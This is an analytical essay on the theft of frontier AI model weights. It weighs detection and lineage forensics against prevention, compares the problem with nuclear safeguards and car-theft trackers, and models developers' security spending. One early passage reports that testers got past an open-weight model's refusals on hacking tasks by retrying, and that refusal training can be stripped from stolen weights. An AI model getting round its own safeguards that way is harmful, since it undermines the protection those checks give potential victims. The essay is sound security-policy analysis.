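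The threat of punishment can deter theft before it happens, even if stolen copies are permanent and harm comes early. Murder is also irreversible, and the police usually arrive afterwards, but the prospect of prison still discourages some people from committing it. Permanent copies and early harm are therefore an argument against relying on detection only if the threat fails to stop some thieves. The strength of that argument depends on how many such thieves there are and which harms they would cause.

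### Whether anyone can recall a copy

Detection cannot undo the theft of model weights, because nobody can check that a thief has deleted every copy. The safeguards built into the weights also offer little protection.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks in AISI's hacking tests, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

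Some harms from stolen weights are temporary, even if the thief keeps the copy permanently. Running a frontier model for many users takes a lot of chips, and other governments can restrict access to them. Customers can leave a product that turns out to be stolen, and newer models eventually make the copy obsolete.

### Whether harm comes before detection

Let *D* be the time from the theft to its detection, *A* the further time until somebody acts effectively, and *H* the time from the theft to the harm. Detection can prevent the harm only if

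*D* + *A* < *H*

No theft has been publicly proven, so any estimate of *D* has to be inferred from how detection works. An alarm on the developer's network might sound within minutes, but lineage forensics can't begin until outsiders can examine the suspect model. The table gives rough judgements for lineage forensics, not measurements.

| Harm | When it begins | When forensics could reveal the theft | What a response could still save |
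|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Weeks or months after the theft, as customers switch | Soon after the thief starts selling | Most later sales in countries that ban the product |
| Lost lead in capability | When the thief first runs the model | Only if the thief shows the model to outsiders | Little of the advantage already gained |
| Misuse without safeguards | Possibly within days | Perhaps never | Later victims, if defenders get a warning |
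| Public release | When somebody posts the file | Within days, because anyone can test it | Almost nothing |

Lost sales are the harm that detection can best limit. A company can't sell a stolen model without showing it to customers, and customers don't all switch at once. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes models as "fairly sticky", or at least stickier than most coverage suggests. If investigators identify a stolen model a month after its launch, a ban can still protect most of the developer's revenue in the countries that enforce it.

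A thief can misuse stolen weights quickly. Fixes for the Firefox browser become public before users receive the update, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an October 2026 experiment that exploited this delay. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A thief with a stronger stolen model could do at least as much, and the victims would have no reason to suspect that the attacker was using it.

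People who favour publishing weights reply that capable models also help defenders. The head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and the company used an open model to defend itself during a breach in 2026. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The argument is weaker still for stolen weights, because defenders gain nothing from a copy that the thief keeps private. The developer can give them access to the original, but it may not know that they urgently need it.

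When stolen weights are released publicly, *D* is very short and detection achieves almost nothing. Investigators could download the file, compare it with the developer's weights and prove the theft within days, but by then thousands of people might have copies. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A state that wants an exclusive advantage has good reason not to publish the weights, so this harm is more likely to come from an insider who believes in open models, or from a criminal who can't find a buyer.

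### How quickly a stolen model loses value

The lost lead is harder to judge because it shrinks with time. Once developers release an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) as good as the stolen one, the thief could get an equivalent for free. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long a stolen model gives the thief an advantage.

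*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models' scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months between January and May 2026.

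The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private results deserve more weight, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. All these estimates also measure from the date a closed model becomes available, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A thief who takes an unreleased model would keep its advantage for longer.

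A simple calculation shows how much a late discovery can save. Suppose the thief's advantage is greatest on the day of the theft and falls in a straight line to zero after *L* months. By month *t* the thief has enjoyed a share of the total benefit equal to

1 − (1 − *t*/*L*)²

| Lifetime of the advantage (*L*) | Benefit gained after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 100% | 100% |
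| 7 months | 27% | 67% | 98% |
| 10 months | 19% | 51% | 84% |

Even if the stolen model gives a ten-month advantage, a government that stops all use of it after six months prevents only about a sixth of the benefit. A short lifetime makes the weights worth less to a thief (*V*), which helps every kind of deterrence. But it also means the thief gets most of the benefit before investigators are likely to finish.

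The same decline also helps denial. Security that delays a thief by six months removes 84% of the benefit of stealing a model with a ten-month lifetime. A developer therefore doesn't have to keep the weights safe forever, at least if the thief wants them for an advantage that open models will soon match.

That last condition fails when a thief uses the model to speed up its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues mean their SL5 draft mainly for companies close to automating such research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If a stolen model lets a rival laboratory work 50% faster for six months, the laboratory does nine months of research in that time. It keeps the extra three months of progress after the stolen model is obsolete. If it trains its next model from scratch, the new weights contain no trace of the theft for a lineage test to find.

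The size of this gain is uncertain. AI research also needs chips for experiments, and a thief with few chips can't use all the ideas that a stolen model produces. A laboratory only three months behind may already have a model nearly as useful as the stolen one. The gain would be largest for a well-equipped state that steals an unreleased model far better than its own. Outsiders are also least likely to notice this kind of theft.

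### What "timely" means for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar race between detection and harm since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Paragraph 28 of its model agreement, INFCIRC/153, gives the aim as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of material, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection" (quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

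Detection is timely if the alarm can come before a state finishes making the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms calls the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into those parts the conversion time. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for their oxides and other unirradiated compounds. Material in used reactor fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve. Inspectors use these times to decide how often to check each kind of material.

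American law has a similar test. According to a legal opinion by GAO, Congress's watchdog, officials considering whether to let another country reprocess nuclear fuel must give the greatest weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance" of the time the material could be made into a bomb. Detection on the day the bomb is finished would not count as timely, even though it would still allow blame to be assigned.

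The conversion time for stolen weights is close to zero. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built its factories, tested its methods and made the bomb's other parts. A thief that has prepared as thoroughly would have chips and software ready, and could probably run the model within hours or days of receiving the complete file. Detection would have to come sooner than that to be timely in the IAEA's sense.

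Diverting nuclear material also leaves a gap in the accounts. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, and a facility that loses that much will have a shortfall when an inspector checks its stock. Copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so no inventory will reveal the theft. The thief can also make as many further copies as they like.

A developer can gain some of the missing time by slowing the theft. If an output limit stretches the copying over weeks, an alarm in the first few days is early enough for the developer to cut the connection while the thief still lacks most of the model's layers. This approach is the closest equivalent to nuclear safeguards, and it does not use lineage forensics.

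The nuclear system is less successful than paragraph 28 might suggest. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that discrepancies in the accounts of plutonium plants in Japan and Europe have gone unresolved for years or even decades, partly because the IAEA hesitated to treat them as violations. Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* finds little evidence that the agency has ever prevented a diversion in time, and says it lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals at every facility. The IAEA has said that the deterrent effect matters in very few cases, if any, since states that accept inspections mostly don't intend to cheat. The nuclear example is therefore good evidence for the rule that warning must come before harm, but much weaker evidence that detection deters a state determined to go ahead, and it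 also shows that inspectors can waste the time they have.

### Whether some thieves don't fear the penalty

Taken literally, this premise applies to few states. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. A government that didn't care about such constraints would have little reason to threaten retaliation for them.

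The argument works just as well with the weaker premise that some thieves expect to gain more from the weights than they lose from the penalty. An intelligence service that uses the model in secret may expect no penalty, and a state that believes the model will decide a military or technological contest may expect one and accept it. Threats like China's strengthen the expectation of a net gain, because a victim that fears retaliation is less likely to punish anyone, which lowers *q*.

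With the revised premise, the argument is convincing when a state secretly uses the stolen model for research or hacking, or when a leaker posts it publicly. In both cases, the harm begins quickly and the thief has little to lose from a lineage test. The argument fails for a company that openly sells a stolen model, because the company fears for its business and most of the harm comes later.

Even for secret use, the claim that only prevention protects overstates how reliable prevention is. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, prevention may fail as well, and the victim will need some way to limit the damage.

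### What detection can still do

Supporters of detection can accept that it comes too late for the first theft but argue that it deters the next one. An IAEA account of safeguards from the 1980s lists the "ignominy and sanctions" that might follow a detected breach as part of the deterrent. A state that sees another thief punished this way will probably raise its own estimate of *q*.

The falling value of stolen models supports this reply. If an advantage lasts about four months, a thief who wants to stay at the frontier has to steal roughly three times a year. If each theft has an independent one-in-five chance of detection, the chance that at least one is detected is 49% in the first year and 74% within two. One discovery may also expose the route the thief used for all of them. But a laboratory that needs only one stolen model to speed up its research can stop after one theft, and a thief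 that never shows its models is much less likely to be detected.

Supporters can also cite the same IAEA account's conclusion that "policies of denial" don't work in the long term. According to the account, secrecy had clearly failed by the early 1950s to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons, and even enrichment technology, which stayed classified, eventually reached ten or more countries. This is a fair warning about secrets that must last for decades, but most frontier weights need protection for only months or a few years, so the eventual failure of secrecy matters less.

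Detection can also limit open commercial use after a theft. Governments can ban a stolen model from public contracts, and cloud companies can refuse to host it. The thief keeps the file but loses many potential customers.

Finally, a victim that detects a theft learns what its rival now has. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A theft ends that period early for whoever the thief chooses to attack, and defenders who don't know about the theft will keep planning as if they still had the full period.

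A government that learns of the theft has an unusual advantage, because the developer still has an identical model. Security teams can run it against their own networks to look for flaws the thief is likely to find, starting with hospitals, power companies and other targets that take longest to repair. This is most useful in the first weeks. A thief normally hasn't shown the model to anyone by then, so the warning will usually have to come from network logs or a spy.

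## How forensics changes a developer's reason to invest in security

The developer decides how well to guard its weights and pays most of the cost. Better lineage forensics changes the return on that spending. If fear of exposure deters thieves, the developer faces fewer attempts and may spend less on security. But it may spend more if exposing a theft also drives away its customers or brings lawsuits against it.

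### Why developers may already spend too little

The standard model of a firm's choice comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm that adds no new security can expect to lose

*t* × *v* × *λ*

Here *t* is the chance of an attempted breach, *v* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *λ* is the firm's loss from a breach. Spending on security lowers *v*, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by just one dollar.

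In an invented example, a developer is considering a $100 million project that would cut the chance that a theft attempt succeeds from 0.3 to 0.1. The chance that somebody makes an attempt is 0.5, and a theft would cost the developer $2 billion. The project reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) × $2 billion, or $200 million, so the developer builds it. The overall chance of theft falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

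The $2 billion covers only the developer's own loss, mainly sales and its lead over competitors. It leaves out harm to others, such as a hospital that criminals attack with the stolen model or a government whose rival gains a military advantage. Suppose the total loss to the developer's country, including the developer's share, is $10 billion. The project is then worthwhile for the country if the chance of an attempt is at least 5%, but for the developer only if it is at least 25%. At 15%, a sensible developer would turn down a project that is worthwhile for its country. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) similarly argues that firms may rationally invest too little in preventing cyber theft because some of the cost falls on others.

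Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, which few people would accept when the loss is a disaster. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much security a country needs, though it is still reasonable for predicting what a developer will choose.

Its best-known result is that, for two broad families of formulas linking spending to security, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. The University of Maryland's business school still presents this ceiling as a practical benchmark (Maryland Smith (2026)). In the example, the expected loss before the project is $300 million, so the ceiling is about $110 million and the project's cost falls just under it. But the ceiling assumes that a firm can buy security in small amounts with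 no fixed costs, which poorly describes shielded buildings and redesigned chips. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that if the fixed costs are high enough, the firm should invest nothing.

In one of the two families, it also makes sense to leave extremely vulnerable information unprotected, because each dollar spent on security protects it so little. Some of RAND's experts are pessimistic about defending against top-priority state operations, and a developer that agrees with them could use this result to justify stopping at SL3.

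A developer's reason to invest in security also depends on what other developers do. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) distinguishes precautions a thief can see, such as bars on a window, from those the thief can't, such as a safe inside the house. Both reduce what a thief takes, but only visible precautions send the thief to another house. When every household buys a safe, burglary becomes less rewarding and less common. A single household ignores this benefit because its own safe has almost no effect on the overall amount of burglary.

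Shavell's main analysis treats theft as only a transfer, so the loss of the goods isn't a cost to society. But a government has no reason to count a foreign intelligence service's gain as offsetting the victim's loss. It should instead compare each victim's precautions with those that all potential victims would choose together. By that standard, each victim spends too little on hidden precautions. It may spend too little or too much on visible ones, because part of their value to the victim comes from diverting the thief to someone else.

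A state that wants a frontier model may not care much whose it is. If one developer announces a hardware limit on data leaving its servers, the state may go after a competitor instead, and the country is no safer. Shavell assumes a very large number of households, but there are only a few frontier developers. Each noticeably affects whether stealing weights is worthwhile at all, so the shortfall in hidden precautions is probably smaller than in Shavell's model.

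### How forensics could weaken prevention

If better forensics cuts the chance of an attempt from 50% to 20%, the project saves only $80 million, less than its cost, so the developer drops it. Attempts then succeed 30% of the time instead of 10%, and the overall chance of theft is 6%, up from 5% before the forensics improved.

The developer is still better off. It used to spend $100 million on security and expect to lose another $100 million to theft. Now it spends nothing and expects to lose $120 million. Its country gains nothing, because if each theft causes a total loss of $10 billion, security spending and expected losses add up to $600 million both before and after, and somebody also has to pay for the forensics.

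In this example, forensics makes theft more likely only if it leaves the chance of an attempt between about 17% and 25%. At 25% or above, the developer keeps the project and everyone gains. Below 25%, the developer drops the project, which triples the success rate of attempts. Theft is still rarer than before if attempts fall by more than two-thirds, to below about 17%.

The result also depends on the project being all or nothing. Gordon and Loeb's formulas imply a milder result for a developer that can adjust its spending gradually. Under the simplest formula in their first family, halving the attempts cuts the chance of theft by about 29%, not 50%, because the developer relaxes its security. Under their second family, the developer relaxes security just enough to leave the chance of theft unchanged, as long as it still spends something. Theft doesn't become more likely in either case. The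 danger is therefore greatest for security that comes in large steps, which includes much of what RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend for defending against states. When attempts fall, a developer that has already paid for a shielded building will keep it, but it could still drop the escorts and code reviews that slow its researchers every day.

*Hackers, Users, Information Security* (Png, Tang and Wang, 2006) describes the same mechanism among software users. Stricter enforcement makes a hacker put in less effort, and users respond by doing less to fix flaws in their software. The paper is inconsistent about the net effect. One of its propositions is that enforcement reduces successful attacks, but its table of results lists the effect as ambiguous.

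*Information Security* (Png and Wang, 2009) extends the comparison to attacks on chosen targets, which are closer to weight theft. Again, enforcement reduces users' losses only if the benefit of deterring attackers outweighs the harm from users relaxing their precautions. For users who value security highly, making precautions easier works better than enforcement against attackers. Frontier developers seem to belong to this group, although a developer that bears a fifth of the loss won't value security as highly as its country does.

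A related argument is that public enforcement replaces private care, because a developer gets some of the protection it would otherwise buy for free when the government investigates thefts and punishes thieves. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing documents about the company's AI technology, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. But the sanctions came three and a half years after the period when prosecutors say Ding copied the files, and they don't compensate Google. A company would be mistaken to neglect its own security in the hope of such help. Public enforcement is a better substitute for private security when it deters future thieves.

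Forensics can also reduce the developer's loss from a theft, because a prompt ban on the stolen model protects sales. Suppose this halves the loss to $1 billion and has no effect on attempts. At a 0.5 chance of an attempt, the project then saves the same $100 million it costs, so the developer has no financial reason to prefer building it. Late detection does much less for the victims of a cyberattack using the stolen model. The developer's loss therefore shrinks faster than everyone else's, and its incentive to invest in security diverges further from its country's.

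The argument that forensics competes with security for money is the weakest of these, at least inside a company. Lineage tests cost very little compared with training a model. Planting fingerprints and keeping evidence fit for a court takes more staff time, but it's hard to imagine a developer cancelling a $100 million project to pay for it. Skilled people and the attention of senior managers are scarcer than money. Managers who think the company can always prove a theft afterwards may find it easier to put off expensive security work.

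### How forensics could strengthen prevention

Developers can learn only from the break-ins they know about. If the real chance of an attempt is 0.5 but the developer believes it is 0.2, it will reject the project because it expects to save $80 million rather than $200 million. This error is likely because, as RAND warns, many state attacks never become public. A lineage match would show the developer that somebody had got in. As Maryland Smith points out, a firm can update the probabilities in Gordon and Loeb's model when it gets new information.

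A developer that searches the market for years and finds no copies of its weights may conclude that nobody is stealing them, even though thieves could be keeping their copies private.

Discovery can also make a theft more expensive for the developer. Until a theft is discovered, the developer may lose sales to the stolen model, but it doesn't have to explain itself to customers, investors or a court. If each theft now has a 60% chance of leading to $1 billion in liability, the developer's expected cost per theft rises from $2 billion to $2.6 billion. Even if the chance of an attempt is 0.2, the project saves the developer $104 million, so the developer builds it and the chance of theft falls to 2%. If the liability payments go to people harmed by the theft, the country's combined cost of security and theft is $300 million, half of what it was before forensics.

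The project's benefit to the developer exceeds its cost by only $4 million, and the project would just break even if the chance of liability were 50%. The benefit is still about half of the original $200 million. Restoring the full incentive would require a liability of $5 billion at the same 60% chance. Embarrassment works the same way as liability, but a developer can truthfully say that a foreign intelligence service is a formidable opponent, and customers may forgive the developer.

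Forensics can also make security more valuable in a way that doesn't depend on harming the developer. In the first worked example of the thief's inequality, the penalty had to exceed $49 billion to deter the thief under weak security, but only $25 billion under the "stronger" kind. A $30 billion penalty therefore deters the thief only if the developer has the stronger security. Without a penalty, the stronger security isn't enough either, because the thief expects to gain $1 billion from an attempt that costs $500 million.

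A developer in this position gets much more from its security because investigators can trace stolen models. But this requires the thief to know about the security and believe in the penalty. The US government's slow response to distillation gives the thief little reason to expect a penalty near $30 billion, and a thief who keeps the model secret will expect an even smaller one.

### What trade secret law asks of the developer

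A developer that can prove copying may also want to sue, and a trade secret claim under US law requires it to show that it tried to keep the weights secret. According to the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to protect it and it has economic value because others don't generally know it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for several western states including California, also requires reasonable measures. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an American law firm's commentary, analyzes frontier model weights under the same definition.

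Companies often lack proof that a rival used their secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees took source code when they left for OpenAI. A judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used any secrets. She dismissed it again in June without allowing xAI to amend it, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that if the suit had survived, xAI would have had to show that stolen code influenced a model that even its builders can't fully explain.

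Courts accept indirect evidence of theft. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused a competitor of using its stolen code. WeRide's expert said nobody could have independently developed the competitor's driving features in the ten weeks since a former employee had left WeRide. The court found this sufficient for a preliminary injunction. This reasoning is harder to apply to frontier AI, where many companies frequently release new capabilities.

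A lineage test could provide much more direct evidence when weights are stolen. The law allows a company to derive the same information independently, but a strong match from a method like MDIR shows that the two models did not start from independent random weights. The test would not have helped xAI much, because source code and research ideas don't leave this kind of trace in a model trained from scratch.

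Forensics therefore makes the developer's legal claim more valuable, and that claim depends on the developer's security. How much security the law requires is a separate question. In Ding's case, prosecutors had to argue that Google had protected its documents, and the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment mentioned security guards, cameras at most building entrances and badges for employees. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 people could open many of the files. They also said some files had no confidentiality notice and some of the information had already appeared in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

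The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The judge later threw out the seven counts of economic espionage but upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets (Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He found that the evidence didn't show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, an issue unrelated to how well Google guarded its files.

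If documents open to so many employees can count as reasonably protected, a developer can go to court with security far below SL4. But one jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and they may hold frontier weights to a higher standard. IPWatchdog's *Definition of a 'Trade Secret' Under the DTSA* (2016) notes that security doesn't have to be "heroic" but should match the value of the secret, and that a defendant can always name another step the owner could have taken. A careful developer would therefore restrict access, label files and keep good logs. These measures are worthwhile, especially against insiders, but they won't stop a capable state.

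The legal incentive also depends on whom the developer can sue. A court order matters to a company that sells products in the United States, including one that knowingly bought stolen weights, but it has almost no effect on an intelligence service. Maldonado doubts that existing trade secret law is enough even against state-affiliated distillation.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

If a developer is liable for thefts that are discovered, it may avoid discovering them. The most reliable lineage tests need the developer's weights, so investigators depend on its cooperation. The developer could decline to run the tests, or decide that a strange entry in its network logs isn't worth pursuing.

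Suppose this cuts the chance of liability in the example from 60% to 20%. The expected cost of a theft is then $2.2 billion, and the project saves only $88 million. If the developer builds the project and deals with thefts openly, it spends $100 million and expects to lose another $52 million. If it skips the project and stays quiet, it expects to lose $132 million in all, which is $20 million less. Liability that was supposed to improve security therefore gives the developer a reason to skip the project and keep thefts secret, and the chance of theft goes back up to 6%.

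A lawsuit creates a similar problem because it lets the other side describe the developer's security failures in public. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Google was mislabelling documents and that "no one seemed to know what the system was." Google nevertheless said it had cooperated with law enforcement. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, so it risked some embarrassment but not a penalty.

There are also reasons to report. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, model a thief who uses one undisclosed software flaw against a series of victims. The flaw is worth

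(expected loot per attack − expected fine per attack) ÷ chance that an attack exposes the flaw

If victims become twice as likely to expose the flaw a thief used, that flaw loses half its value to the thief, even if nobody is caught. A company known for sharing what it learns is therefore a less attractive target. Schechter and Smith mention a study of household burglary that is consistent with this.

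This gives a developer a good reason to want a reputation for reporting, but a weaker reason to report a particular theft. By then the weights are gone, and much of the benefit of reporting goes to other companies that can now fix the flaw, while the developer faces the liability at once. In the example, a developer that says nothing has a 20% chance of paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $200 million, so reporting is cheaper only if it reduces the liability below that amount.

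A developer can also conceal some thefts more easily than others. If a foreign company sells the stolen model, outsiders can compare its answers with those of the developer's public service, and the developer can't stop them. But if an intelligence service uses the model in secret, which is the kind of theft a government most needs to hear about, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs.

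### When each effect is stronger

The project is worth building for the developer when

*t* × (fall in success rate) × (*λ* + *dF*) > cost of the project

where *d* is the chance that a theft leads to liability and *F* is the size of that liability. Forensics lowers *t* and often lowers *λ*, but it raises *d*. It increases the return on security only if (*λ* + *dF*) grows by a larger factor than *t* shrinks.

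| Invented case | Chance of an attempt | Developer's loss per theft | Project saves | Developer's choice | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forensics | 0.5 | $2.0bn | $200m | Build | 5% |
| Forensics deters some thieves | 0.2 | $2.0bn | $80m | Drop | 6% |
| The same, with a 60% chance of liability | 0.2 | $2.6bn | $104m | Build | 2% |
| The same, but the developer hides thefts | 0.2 | $2.2bn | $88m | Drop | 6% |
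| Forensics deters most thieves | 0.1 | $2.0bn | $40m | Drop | 3% |
| Forensics deters nobody, with a 60% chance of liability | 0.5 | $2.6bn | $260m | Build | 5% |

The last row is the only one where forensics raises the project's value to the developer above its starting level. Attempts don't fall, because thieves ignore the threat of exposure, but the developer still has to take that threat into account. In this example the developer would have built the project anyway, and the chance of theft doesn't change. A $250 million project would have been too expensive without forensics but would now go ahead.

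The outcome also depends on whether thieves can see the security. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm's spending doesn't change the chance of an attempt. If the project discourages enough thieves to cut that chance from 0.2 to 0.1, it saves $100 million and breaks even without any liability. When forensics improves, the developer therefore keeps more of its reason to invest in visible security than in hidden security, although some of the discouraged thieves may have moved on to a competitor.

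The type of thief probably matters most. A company that wants to sell a stolen model openly has good reason to fear a lineage test, so forensics could sharply reduce such attempts. Developers are most likely to relax their security against this kind of thief, but these thefts are also the hardest to hide, so liability or embarrassment could keep developers careful.

Forensics has little direct effect on an intelligence service that uses the model in secret, because it deters few such attempts and exposes few such thefts. But the access controls and output limits that protect a developer against this thief also protect it against commercial thieves, who are the most likely to take its customers. If forensics deters the commercial thieves, the developer loses much of its commercial reason to pay for the controls. The remaining attempts come mainly from states, and a larger share of the harm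 falls on people outside the company.

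## Evidence from car theft, nuclear material and data breaches

Nobody has measured how thieves or developers respond to lineage forensics, because nobody has publicly proven the theft of a frontier model. The data on car theft are better because it is common, owners usually report it, and manufacturers introduced trackers and locks on some cars before others, which lets researchers compare the results. Research on nuclear material and data breaches is less directly relevant, but it bears on who should be held responsible for a loss and whether mandatory disclosure makes firms more careful.

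### Tracking stolen cars

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. It doesn't stop a thief from driving away, and nothing on the outside of the car reveals it. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), which summarizes a study by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt.

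LoJack reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and ten more American markets by the end of 1994. After it arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed to the declines. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. Theft fell less in the rest of each state, and other crimes hardly changed, so there is little sign that thieves moved to the suburbs or took up burglary.

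Only 1.5% to 2% of cars had LoJack in the areas Ayres and Levitt studied, according to Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008). His model suggests how so few trackers could have such a large effect. A "chop shop", which dismantles stolen cars for parts, risks discovery each time it accepts a car. If 2% of cars carry a tracker, a shop that takes in 50 has a 64% chance of receiving at least one. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

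Most of the benefit of LoJack went to people who hadn't bought it. Thieves can't tell which cars have the device, so they have to worry about all of them, and a buyer's car is no less likely to be stolen than a neighbour's. NBER reports that buyers and their insurers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Ayres and Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) that an extra LoJack in high-crime areas was worth fifteen times what it cost society. These results fit Shavell's theory that victims spend too little on hidden precautions.

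LoJack looks like a strong argument for detection, since it works only after the theft. But it also takes the car back, and nobody can take back copied weights. In Gonzalez-Navarro's model, a thief steals a car when

*B*(1 − *p*) − *Jp* ≥ *C*

Here *B* is what the chop shop pays, *p* is the chance that the police get to the car first, *J* is the thief's loss from jail, and *C* is the cost of stealing the car. Suppose *B* is $2,000, *p* is 0.5 and *C* is $300. Jail then deters the thief only if it is worse than losing $1,400. If the thief kept the $2,000 even when caught, as a state keeps weights it has stolen, the first term would be *B* instead of *B*(1 − *p*), and jail would have to be worse than losing $3,400. LoJack's success therefore overstates what the same chance of being traced would achieve against weight theft.

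The thief's uncertainty carries over better to model weights, especially if developers keep some of their lineage tests secret. Coverage is also less of a problem than it was for LoJack, because training leaves traces in every model. However, an intelligence service can keep a stolen model to itself, whereas a chop shop has to sell its cars or their parts.

From 2001, Ford installed the LoJack tracker free of charge in selected new models sold in certain Mexican states, eventually four. Its dealers advertised this, and thieves knew which models had the tracker. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compared insurers' theft records from before and after the programme began, covering 1999 to 2004. The protected models' risk of theft fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by about 22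 a year, so 18% of the reduction was displaced to those states. The paper found no clear increase in thefts of other models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular model.

The estimate of displacement isn't very stable. In the 2008 version of his study, which covered more Ford models, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the thefts that LoJack prevented. Displacement could also be higher for weights, because a government may not care whose frontier model it steals, whereas someone who needs a door for a Ford can't use one from a Nissan.

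### Locking the engine

An engine immobiliser is a form of denial. It cuts a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, so a thief can't hot-wire the car. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring one in every new car from October 1998. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule as a natural experiment. Careful owners often buy extra security, which makes it hard to separate a device's effect from the owner's. Here the date of manufacture determined which cars had the device. They followed 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and compared cars built before and after the immobiliser became standard, allowing for car age, model and year of theft. Manufacturers made the change in different years, which helped to separate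 the immobiliser's effect from that of other improvements.

The published version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) concludes that the device cut car theft by about 40%. That figure subtracts the thefts that moved to older cars without the device, which cancelled roughly a third of the benefit. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700. The 2013 version cites estimates of between €5,000 and €12,000 for the total cost of a vehicle theft to society, so the rule requiring immobilisers was clearly worthwhile.

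The gains went to different people than with LoJack. Owners of new cars got the protection they had paid for, while owners of older cars faced more theft for some years. This increase seems to have been smaller for the last cars built without an immobiliser. Thieves may have avoided them because they looked most like protected cars, but van Ours and Vollaard lacked the data to be sure. Displacement faded as drivers scrapped old cars and thieves ran out of easy alternatives.

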